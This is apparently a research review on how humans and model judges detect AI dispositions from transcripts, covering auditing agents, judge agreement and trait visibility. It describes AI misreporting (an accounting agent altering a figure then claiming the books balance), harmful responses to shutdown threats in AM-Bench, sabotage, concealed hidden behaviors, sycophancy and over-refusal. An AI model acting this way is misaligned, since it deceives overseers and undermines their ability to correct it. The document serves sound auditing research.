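In the batch versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

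The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.

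Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Some tools that did well on their own failed to help the agent. The researchers give three reasons for this tool-to-agent gap:

- *The agent underused the tool.* In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, it never tried it.
- *Noise distracted it.* Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued ideas from the summaries that were wrong. Models pushed toward honesty admitted to faults they did not have.
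- *It drew the wrong conclusion.* One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

These failures occur at different steps of Funder's model. An agent that never uses a tool misses evidence at the availability step. One that mistakes enthusiasm for sycophancy fails at the utilization step, an error that a better tool alone would not correct.

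The results also suggest limits on what a judge can infer from transcripts alone. The chat-only agent failed in nearly two thirds of runs, even though it could choose its own questions, which a reader of existing transcripts cannot do. Its success varied widely by behavior. It identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17. With the Petri summaries, the figures were 37 and 41, so different transcripts revealed different dispositions. The agent rarely detected one model's favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers by chatting. When that model wrote the user's messages in batches, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in conversation and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

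The success rates may understate or overstate how often other audits would succeed. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably use the tools better. But behaviors that researchers implant through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The scoring was also generous, since the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

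*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was an easier test than AuditBench. With only two harmless models, the result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, by the usual 5% standard.

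## How people and models read transcripts

An accounting agent takes 200 steps to reconcile a shop's books. At step 140 it changes one figure so that two totals match, and at the end it reports that everything balances. Two evaluators read the transcript, and both rate the agent honest. One skimmed the middle and never saw step 140, which is a failure of detection, the second-to-last step in Funder's model. The other saw the change but took it for the correction of a typing error, which is a failure of utilization, the last step.

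The two ratings are identical, so the auditor can't tell from them who made which mistake, but can find out by pointing both evaluators to step 140 and asking them to rate the agent again. The evaluator who skimmed will probably change the verdict, and the other will probably keep it. Pointing to a step suggests something is wrong with it, so the auditor should also point to some harmless steps and check how often that lowers a rating. The evaluator who skimmed needs more time or a shorter transcript, while the other needs the shop's receipts or a better idea of what an honest correction looks like.

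### What good judges know

Some people judge strangers more accurately than others do, but strangers vary more in how easy they are to judge. In 2005, Neil Christiansen and colleagues found that accurate judges tended to have more "dispositional intelligence", knowledge of how traits show in behavior and which traits go together. In 2008, Letzring found that accurate judges also tended to be agreeable, well adjusted and socially skilled.

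Social skill probably helps people judge others because people reveal more to someone who puts them at ease, but it doesn't help an evaluator reading a finished transcript. Knowledge of traits is more useful, though most of it concerns people. The equivalent for AI systems would be knowing which of their behaviors occur together. An evaluator might learn this by rating models with implanted dispositions and then finding out which cues were informative.

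### Halo and overattribution

The halo effect is the influence of someone's general impression of a person or model on their ratings of specific traits. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's different qualities were more strongly correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. For example, ratings of physique correlated 0.31 with ratings of intelligence. A transcript reader who likes a model's clear, courteous replies may rate it as more honest than the evidence warrants.

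A halo effect is hard to tell apart from a real link between traits. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as resisting flattery and protecting private data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviors. A single factor accounted for 60% of the variance, which Petrova and Burden interpret as a general alignment factor.

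A halo effect could produce the same pattern, but each scenario tested one behavior, so a good impression from one conversation could not directly raise the score for another. The halo effect would have to come from something that recurs in all of a model's replies, such as a polished style. Capability is another candidate, since the general factor correlated 0.72 with an index of capability across 19 models. Researchers could test for a halo effect by having another model rewrite every reply in the same plain style and checking whether the correlations between behaviors shrink.

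In the classic demonstration of overattribution, the mistake of attributing to character what circumstances caused, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The students in the 1967 study estimated each writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favor). When they believed that the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favorable essay and 17.4 for the critical one. When they knew that someone else had assigned the side, the estimates were still 44.1 and 22.9, about half the original gap. Some gap may be reasonable, because an assigned essay can still reveal a little about its writer, but the assignment explained which side the essay took.

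A model's standing instructions are much like the assignment. In the dialogues that Nagao and colleagues studied, an instruction to use a rational or an emotional style explained 41% of the variance in the model judge's conscientiousness ratings, compared with 7% for an instruction to be conscientious. A reader who took those ratings as facts about the model would make the students' mistake. The Castro study suggests that showing judges the instructions won't be enough to prevent it. Showing them how other models behaved under the same instructions may also help.

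Judges can also attribute a bad intention to an agent that did not understand what it was doing. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models simulated office jobs in which the agent came across a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and a harmful way to respond to it. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, decided whether the agent had acted harmfully and whether its written reasoning contained four elements: recognition of the threat, recognition of the opportunity, recognition that taking it was wrong, and a justification. Gemini 3 Flash acted harmfully in 54.6% of its responses, but only 30% of all its responses contained all four elements, so at least 45% of the harmful ones lacked one or more. Some of those may reflect poor understanding of the situation, though a model's written reasoning can also omit things that influenced its action.

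### Models as judges of people

A language model's ability to judge character from text is easier to test on people than on AI systems, because psychologists have better criteria for checking judgments about people. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model) on 518 transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated each speaker's Big Five scores, and the study compared these estimates with the results of a ten-item questionnaire that the speakers had filled in during the same session.

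The models' estimates were poor. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. The highest for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". Asking the models to reason step by step did not improve their estimates. The models also rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious.

Two other figures from the study are much weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. In most conditions, over 70% of estimates were within one point of the true score, but a judge who gave everyone a 3 would be within one point of every person who scored between 2 and 4. The estimates were also highly repeatable, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 1.00 for GPT-4o Mini's trait ratings over three runs. However, a model that made the same mistakes in every run would also have high reliability.

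Wright, Ringwald and colleagues reported much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026). They had commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude rate people's personalities from recordings of their spontaneous thoughts and from daily video diaries. The ratings matched the people's self-descriptions about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the ratings also predicted the people's emotions, stress, social behavior and mental health diagnoses, which provides a check on the ratings separate from the personality questionnaire.

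Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- *The situation.* Zhu and colleagues' interviewers followed a script, and everyone answered the same questions. People who say whatever comes to mind also choose their topics, which can itself be a cue.
- *The number of occasions.* Diaries cover several days, so passing moods cancel out to some extent. An interview is a single occasion.
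- *The cleaning of the text.* Zhu and colleagues removed capital letters and punctuation and cut repeated words and filler phrases. Hesitant speech may be a cue to nervousness, and after the cleaning less of it was available to the judge.
- *The criterion.* Ten questions leave only two per trait, which makes for noisy scores. But this can't explain everything. Even if the questionnaire's reliability were only 0.60, correcting for it would raise 0.25 to just 0.32.
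- *The judges.* GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, and the other two were open-weight models.

Neither study varied these one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. The amount of text seems less important. With 100 tokens of an interview, most of GPT-4o Mini's correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and the full interview didn't raise them further. Both studies used models without special training, so the lack of it doesn't explain the gap, though it may have lowered accuracy in both. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models without special training matched self-reports worst, and agreement rose with more customization.

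Wright and colleagues' results show that a model can find and weigh cues to human personality in ordinary speech. That skill may not carry over to judging AI systems, because how well the same cues indicate dispositions can be quite different for AI systems than for people.

### Same score, different reasons

When studying AI systems, researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its ratings with those of people who read the same transcripts. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations on the same scale that their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, used. The judge's scores correlated 0.84 with the people's average scores and differed from them by about half a point on average.

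The raters and the judge also marked which good and bad behaviors they had seen, using a list written for each scenario. Petrova and Burden measured their agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's marks that most raters also made) with recall (the share of the raters' marks that the judge also made). For good behaviors, precision was 0.76, recall 0.63 and F1 0.69. For bad behaviors, F1 was only 0.11.

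Readers can agree on a reply's score but not on its faults. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a user with depression wants to quit a stable job and become a day trader, against a therapist's advice, and begs the model for encouragement. The listed faults are telling the user to follow the dream, dismissing the therapist's advice, and putting the user's feelings above their safety. If the model replies "trust yourself and go for it", two readers might both give the reply a 1, even if one marks only the first fault and the other only the third.

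F1 also ignores the boxes that both the people and the judge leave empty. Suppose that 50 transcripts are each checked for three faults, which makes 150 boxes. People mark 20 and the judge marks 16, but only two marks coincide. Precision is 2/16, recall is 2/20 and F1 is 0.11. The people and the judge still agree on 118 of the 150 boxes (79%). If their marks fall mostly on the same bad transcripts, their overall scores will agree too.

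The choice of conversations also made a high correlation easier to reach. Petrova and Burden selected 12 that the judge had scored 5, eight that it had scored 1 or 2, and 30 that it had scored 3 or 4. If the scores were evenly split within the last two groups, the 20 clear cases account for about 89% of the variance in the judge's scores. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore mostly evidence that the judge can separate clear successes from clear failures. People disagreed with each other most about the borderline cases, with a standard deviation of 1.01 in their scores, compared with 0.33 for failures.

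These results support using the judge to rank models by overall conduct, but give little support for using it to identify which fault a developer should fix. The low F1 could come from the human ratings as well as the judge, since Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may have been ambiguous or the rating software unclear. It also doesn't separate failures of detection from failures of utilization. A judge that leaves "dismisses the therapist's advice" unmarked may have overlooked the relevant sentence or read it as respect for the user's choice.

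Other studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each flag 10% of transcripts as deceptive. If they flagged at random, they would still agree on 82% of transcripts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

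To check the AM-Bench judge, Zhang and colleagues had a human expert label 105 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 on whether the agent had acted harmfully and 0.68 on its reasoning. The judge's typical errors were failures of utilization, in which it took neutral phrases as malicious or factual summaries as justifications. The researchers attribute the first error to how the scoring instructions framed the task. The false alarms seem to depend on the scenario, since the judge flagged at most 1.3% of any model's responses when the scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity.

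*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly elsewhere. Two model judges scored nearly five million responses for eight kinds of bad behavior, and one person labeled a small sample. The table shows kappa for some of these behaviors.

| Behavior | Llama 3.1 70B and the person | GPT-4.1 mini and the person | The two model judges |
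|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 | Between 0.69 and 0.88 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 | Above 0.88 |
| Average of all eight | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two model judges agreed with each other least about sycophancy, but on that trait each agreed with the person at least as well as it did on average. On deception, the models agreed with each other much more than with the person, so their agreement is little evidence that they were right. These figures are rough because each comparison with the person used only 14 to 32 responses. The person's sample also contained extra difficult cases, though adjusting for this did not raise agreement in a related set of responses.

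In that related set, Llama agreed with the person more closely than GPT-4.1 mini did about which responses were misaligned (0.74 compared with 0.62), but less closely about which were refusals (0.75 compared with 0.89). Despite these differences, both judges ranked all eight models in the same order of susceptibility to emergent misalignment.

### Encoding a cue and misreading it

Researchers can only infer from a human judge's ratings whether the judge missed a cue or misread it, but they can examine the network of an open-weight model judge directly. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread*, where models judged whether a person or an AI system had written a German text, a question with a known answer. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The judges were six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each tested before and after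 the training that turns a model into an assistant.

Laubrock measured each model's own answer from the probabilities it gave to the words for "human" and "AI". Laubrock also used probes, simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples to predict authorship from a network's internal activity, and tested them on texts they had not learned from. If a probe succeeds where the model's answer fails, the information reached the network but the model did not use it correctly. This resembles what Funder calls successful detection followed by failed utilization, a parallel Laubrock also draws.

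The study reports accuracy as d′, which measures how well a judge separates two groups, regardless of the cutoff used. A d′ of zero means the judge does no better than chance, and a negative value means the judge ranks the groups the wrong way round. The table also gives each d′ as the probability that the judge rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Qwen3 8B's answers after training | Gemma 3 12B's answers after training |
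|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 (83%) | −0.80 (29%) | −0.81 (28%) |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 (97%) | −1.01 (24%) | 0.07 (52%) |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 (over 99%) | −0.02 (49%) | 0.68 (68%) |

The later training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. A lens model analysis of the chat messages suggests why some models did worse than chance. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each text and compared how the models weighted each property with how well it actually distinguished AI writing from the students'. The matching index, G, was −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.58 for the larger Gemma model. These two models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in these messages the AI systems had used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students.

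Some failures came simply from a cutoff set too high. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled as AI at most 14% of the messages it had written, but its confidence ratings still ranked AI messages above human ones in 69–90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. The model used the cues fairly well, so an evaluator could correct the problem by lowering the cutoff. That would not help a judge that ranks the texts in reverse.

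When Laubrock placed 16 correctly labeled texts before each chat message, accuracy rose reliably in eight of 11 cases, though some models stayed below chance. In another experiment, Laubrock trained one model on about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles. Its answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but became reversed on the chat messages. A probe trained on newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. The cues to AI authorship differ between kinds of text, so a judge can learn a valid rule in one setting and be misled by it in another. The same could happen to a judge of sycophancy who trains on customer service transcripts and then reads coding sessions.

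The later training sometimes helps. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes could identify the answer almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered badly before the later training and did well afterwards.

A successful probe is only limited evidence that the network itself detected who wrote a text. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the network may have preserved the wording without forming any judgment about the author. The probes also learned from labeled examples which patterns matter. Although authorship is not a disposition, the same method would work for studying judges of dispositions if researchers had transcripts from models with implanted dispositions. They could then find out whether a judge that misses a deceptive model needs better access to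 the evidence or better training in interpreting it.

### Errors that judges share

Because model judges share many of their mistakes, evaluators gain less than they might expect from averaging several judges' ratings. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate ρ. The sum of *k* errors then contains *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the average:

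error variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With σ² = 1, the results are:

| Number of judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

With more judges the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays at 0.4. Seven judges who share errors to this extent are about as good as two independent ones.

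Length is a likely source of shared error. Earlier research that Petrova and Burden cite found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers. If all seven judges take length as a sign of care, they will all overrate a long-winded model, and averaging their ratings won't remove the error. This is worse than general leniency, which also survives averaging but raises every model's rating equally, without changing the ranking. An evaluator can measure the effect by padding some replies with empty sentences and checking how much the ratings rise.

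Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor replies from its own model family. Petrova and Burden tested for it by having judges from three companies score the same set of about 450 transcripts. All three judges rated Claude models higher than other models, Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.34 points, GPT-5.2 by 0.39, and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.35. After adjusting for how widely each judge spread its scores, Petrova and Burden put the preference specific to the Claude judge at about 0.01 points.

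This is good evidence against a bias that only the Claude judge has, but it can't rule out one that all three judges share. If all three favor the way Claude models phrase things, each will rate those models higher, just as it would if they behaved better. The human ratings are some reassurance, but people may favor the same phrasing.

Domingues and colleagues tested whether averaging two judges' scores improved agreement with the person's labels. The average agreed with the labels at κ = 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 of the better judge alone. Averaging may not have helped because the judges made some of the same errors, or because the second judge was weaker.

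Evaluators can gain more by adding a judge whose errors have a different cause than by adding another judge of the same kind. For the accounting agent, the added judge could be a program that compares the books with the shop's receipts. The program would miss a misleading tone that a reader might notice, but a confident final message would not influence it.

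## Why some traits are easier to see than others

Anyone reading an accounting agent's reports can see that they are long, but may need the receipts to see that the agent falsifies figures. Psychologists use the term *trait visibility* for how openly a trait shows in observable behavior. Talkativeness is highly visible because it consists of talking, while a tendency to daydream is much less visible because a daydreamer can look just like someone who is listening.

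Visibility is easy to confuse with three other properties:

- *Relevance* concerns a particular occasion. A talkative person riding alone in an elevator does nothing relevant to talkativeness, but the trait is still a visible one.
- *Frequency* is how often the behavior occurs. An assistant that deletes a user's files once in 10,000 conversations does something rare but obvious. An assistant that slightly favors one company's products may do so every day without any single recommendation looking odd.
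- *Evaluativeness* is how strongly people regard a trait as good or bad. Rudeness and talkativeness are both visible, but people mind rudeness much more.

An evaluator needs different methods for rarity and low visibility. Reading more transcripts will eventually turn up the deleted files. To detect the favoritism, the evaluator could send the same request twice with the company names swapped and compare the recommendations.

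Highly evaluative traits, meaning those seen as clearly good or bad, can be harder to judge because people hide their bad qualities, or because judges' ratings depend on how much they like the target. These traits can also seem visible when they aren't. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read chats with an agreeable and a less agreeable chatbot. They rated the agreeable one as more conscientious (5.50 compared with 4.33) and more emotionally stable (5.39 compared with 3.33). The chatbots may have differed in those ways too, but if the gap in conscientiousness ratings was only a halo effect, it doesn't show how visible conscientiousness was.

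### Visibility and closeness in people

Funder and Dobroth found in 1987 that people agree more about someone's more visible traits. To measure visibility, they had raters score a standard set of personality descriptions on how easy each would be to judge in another person. They then compared these scores with how closely different people's descriptions of the same person matched.

This result is also some evidence that agreement reflects what people have observed. If acquaintances agreed only because they shared stereotypes or had gossiped about the target, they might agree about daydreaming as much as about talkativeness. The argument isn't conclusive, because people may also gossip more about what they can see.

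Connelly and Ones compared how visible the Big Five traits are by pooling correlations between people's self-descriptions and others' ratings of them. They class extraversion as high in visibility, and openness and emotional stability as low, because those two traits mostly concern thoughts and feelings. Agreeableness is the most evaluative trait. The figures below are for a single rater, corrected for how much ratings fluctuate over time.

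| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Openness | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Strangers judge extraversion most accurately and emotional stability least accurately. Family members also have their largest advantage over strangers on emotional stability. Connelly and Ones suggest that people rarely share their worries and self-doubt with a colleague or a new acquaintance. Frequent contact doesn't make up for this, since colleagues see each other often but judge emotional stability little better than strangers do. Similarly, roommates reached 0.60 on openness, while people who merely lived in the same house or dormitory reached 0.15.

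Connelly and Ones also estimated what the correlations would be if researchers could average the ratings of unlimited raters of the same kind. The correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.91 for family members rating agreeableness, but only from 0.10 to 0.22 for strangers rating emotional stability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.76 for five relatives rating agreeableness and about 0.18 for five strangers rating emotional stability.

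The relatives seem to have plenty of evidence between them but interpret it differently, and averaging their ratings removes much of that difference. Adding more strangers hardly helps, because they lack the evidence. Connelly and Ones therefore attribute the low single-rater figures for agreeableness mainly to judges' personal reactions, rather than to the people being rated hiding their unpleasant side.

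The 0.91 is uncertain because the data on relatives' agreement about agreeableness come from only five samples. Self-descriptions are also an imperfect criterion, and according to Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model, they are better for some traits than for others. Strangers' agreement with each other is an even worse criterion. Their ratings of extraversion correlate 0.48 with each other but only 0.27 with the target's self-description, and for openness the correlations are 0.37 and 0.16. Shared stereotypes could produce this gap.

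Strangers agreed less about people's traits when they had only text, as readers of transcripts do, than when they watched and listened to people behaving naturally. Agreement between two raters ranged from 0.11 for emotional stability to 0.28 for extraversion with text or electronic messages, and from 0.36 for openness to 0.59 for extraversion with natural behavior. The text figures come from three or four samples with about 240 people rated in all. The type of material made little difference, however, to how well strangers' ratings matched people's descriptions of themselves.

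A person's written messages leave out their voice and face. A chatbot that communicates only in writing has neither, so its transcript may leave out less. But the transcript can still omit the equivalent of a person's private life, such as the model's reasoning or its conduct in other settings.

### Simulated people with assigned traits

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, tested whether some traits are also easier to see than others when language models play both the targets and the judges. They had GPT-4o play 100 simulated people, each assigned a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. The prompt described these levels with adjectives, such as "timid, silent, unsociable" for a fairly introverted target.

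GPT-4o also played each target's 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five colleagues. Each observer talked with the target five times without seeing its personality prompt, then rated it on 50 statements, including one about being "the life of the party". Huang and Hadfi averaged the observers' ratings and correlated them with the assigned levels. They also recruited 16 people, each of whom read five of the dialogues and rated the target on the same questionnaire.

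| Trait | Observers and assigned levels | Observers and human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The low figure for openness fits its low visibility in people. Neuroticism is harder to see in people than extraversion, but observers tracked it just as well in the models. One likely reason is that the researchers had a model write scenarios in which the target's personality could be observed, and label each scenario with the traits it assessed. Another is that the prompt told targets to reflect their traits in their responses, whereas a nervous person may keep quiet about their worries at work.

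There are too few human ratings to support a firm conclusion. With 16 readers, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.76. When Huang and Hadfi repeated the comparison with other models, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.25 for Qwen2.5 and 0.59 for Llama 3.

The correlations rose with the number of observers and levelled off at about five to seven. The first five observers raised the correlation for conscientiousness a lot, but no number of observers raised it much for openness. Ratings of openness therefore resemble strangers' ratings of emotional stability. Either the conversations contained little evidence of openness, or all the observers misread it in the same way.

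But seven judges may not always be enough. All 15 observers ran on the same model and probably shared errors. If the judges made different errors, adding more than seven might still improve accuracy.

The assigned trait levels are also a questionable standard for judging accuracy. Huang and Hadfi describe a target called Ethan, who was meant to be "very disagreeable". When his mentor asked for advice about a project, Ethan apologized for not being much help and suggested dividing resources evenly. The observers rated his agreeableness 3.0 out of 5 on average, which seems a fair reading of what he said. Ethan rated himself 1.7, but he had the personality prompt in his context when he answered.

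Across the 100 targets, too, observers rated agreeableness an average of 0.91 points higher than the targets rated themselves. Human readers' agreeableness ratings were closer to the observers' ratings, differing from them by an average of 0.47 points and from the self-ratings by 1.19. Huang and Hadfi speculate that the discrepancy arises because models are trained to please users. If so, training can hide the bad end of an evaluative trait even when the model is prompted to show it.

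### How the task changes what shows

In an older and larger experiment with human observers, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Can LLM “Self-report”?*) created 500 chatbots with GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt gave it one of five tasks and five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", for the high or low end of one Big Five trait. Each chatbot had one user, who chatted with it for eight turns on average and then rated its personality from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher users rated the chatbots at the high end of each trait than those at the low end.

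| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.63 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Neuroticism | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 1.14 | −0.04 | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Users could easily tell agreeable chatbots from disagreeable ones. In job interviews, for example, the average ratings were 4.20 and 1.57. Conscientiousness was clear in travel planning (4.60 and 3.20) but not in guided learning, where the chatbot explained a difficult topic (4.20 and 4.17).

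Each average covers only ten chatbots, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The 95% interval for the conscientiousness gap is about −0.75 to 0.81 in guided learning and 0.62 to 2.18 in travel planning. The contrast between the two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study could have missed a moderate gap in guided learning.

The tasks probably differ in how much room they leave for carelessness. A careless trip planner can get the dates, the budget or the traveler's preferences wrong. When GPT-4o explains a topic, it may produce an orderly explanation whatever personality its prompt specifies. Guided learning would then be a strong situation for conscientiousness, and a user who saw no difference between the chatbots could be right.

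Agreeableness was the easiest trait to tell apart in every task, although a single rater judging people does relatively poorly on it. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues compared extremes, whereas most people are in the middle, where judges' personal reactions matter more. These chatbots also had instructions to express rudeness, which people have reasons to restrain. And a hostile assistant stands out because assistants are normally polite.

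Zou and colleagues also gave the chatbots three personality questionnaires. The average correlation between the questionnaires was 0.85, but their correlation with users' ratings was only 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other traits. For conscientiousness, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.44 in public service and 0.39 in travel planning, but near zero in guided learning (0.03) and social support (−0.03), the same two tasks in which users saw no difference between high and low conscientiousness.

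The low correlations may exaggerate the mismatch. In each task, only 20 of the 100 chatbots had a prompt about the trait in question. The other 80 may have differed little on it, which would lower the correlation even if users judged well.

Users' ratings may also reflect how satisfied they were. In travel planning, users tended to enjoy using the chatbots they rated as conscientious (a correlation of 0.76), but in guided learning the correlation was only 0.24. Perhaps a careful planner is more pleasant to use, or perhaps users who liked their itinerary assumed the planner had been careful. A researcher could separate these explanations by inserting an error users are unlikely to notice, such as a museum visit on a day when the museum is closed. If the ratings of conscientiousness don't fall, users are not basing them on the planner's accuracy.

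Later studies support the idea that the task affects how easily a trait can be seen. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, prompted agents to be extraverted or introverted and ran a text classifier on what they said. When the agents answered ice-breaking questions, the classifier labeled 97.5% of the extravert's utterances as extraverted, compared with 50% of the introvert's. In a dispute over a refund, it labeled 68% of each agent's utterances as extraverted.

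Thirty people who watched videos of the agents could tell the extraverts from the introverts. The scenario had no significant overall effect on their ratings, but the difference between the agents could still have been easier to see in one scenario than in another. Unlike the classifier, the viewers could also use the agents' voices, faces and gestures, though most said that the words influenced them more.

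Openness and neuroticism may also be easier to see than the human pattern suggests, if the topic brings them out. Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *M2HRI*, showed people videos of two robots at opposite ends of one trait. The robots discussed unconventional hobbies to bring out openness, the loss of a pet to bring out neuroticism, and a choice between studying and a party to bring out conscientiousness. In these short interactions, openness and neuroticism were easier to notice than conscientiousness. The result for openness is the opposite of Huang and Hadfi's, though only 15 people judged each trait.

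Which traits are easiest to see in these experiments depends on how strongly the prompt expresses a trait, what the agents talk about and who is judging, so the results don't establish one order for all AI systems. Many of the topics were also chosen to make a trait show, which ordinary users don't do. *FATE-5* (2026) likewise uses two conversation topics for each trait and asks judges only about that trait. When asked which of two agents showed more of it, people answered "I don't know" in 5.2% of cases. They might give that answer much more often for a random pair of customer-service transcripts.

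Letting a judge answer "not enough evidence" matters most for traits that are hard to see. Nagao and colleagues told their model judge to give a neutral score of 3 out of 5 when the evidence was weak or unclear, and to say so in its explanation. The scores alone therefore don't distinguish a moderately neurotic model from one that was never in a situation where neuroticism would show. If many transcripts contain no evidence, the average will also move toward 3, and the model will look more moderate than it is.

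### Dispositions that matter for safety

Safety evaluators are rarely most interested in politeness and talkativeness. The table ranks five other dispositions by how visible they are likely to be to someone reading ordinary transcripts. The ranking is a judgment based on results from separate studies rather than on one study that measured all five.

| Disposition | What the reader has to recognize | Likely visibility | Basis |
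|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Replies longer than the task needs | Very high | Direct evidence on length |
| Over-refusal | A harmless request that the model did not fulfill | High | Evidence on spotting refusals; the rest is inference |
| Sycophancy | Praise or agreement that the facts don't support | Medium | Mixed evidence |
| Dishonesty under pressure | A claim the model had reason to think was false | Low | Limited evidence |
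| Concealed aims | A purpose the model avoids revealing | Very low | Mostly inference |

*Verbosity* is visible in every reply, and a program can measure length exactly. But length also depends on the type of conversation, so a reader has to compare agents in similar conversations. In Han and colleagues' 2025 study, the extraverted agents averaged 91 words per utterance in the ice-breaking conversation and 56 in the refund dispute. The introverted agents also averaged 56 in the ice-breaking conversation, so a reader who saw the extravert only in the dispute and the introvert only in the ice-breaking conversation would find them equally talkative.

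*Over-refusal* is easy to see when the model refuses outright. In the work by Domingues and colleagues, two model judges agreed well with a person about which responses were refusals. Recognizing that a refusal was unnecessary is harder, because the reader has to know that the request was harmless. A friendly reply that avoids the question, like the one about cleaning products, is even harder to notice. Over-refusal therefore ranks below verbosity in visibility, even though a flat refusal may be the most noticeable thing a model can write.

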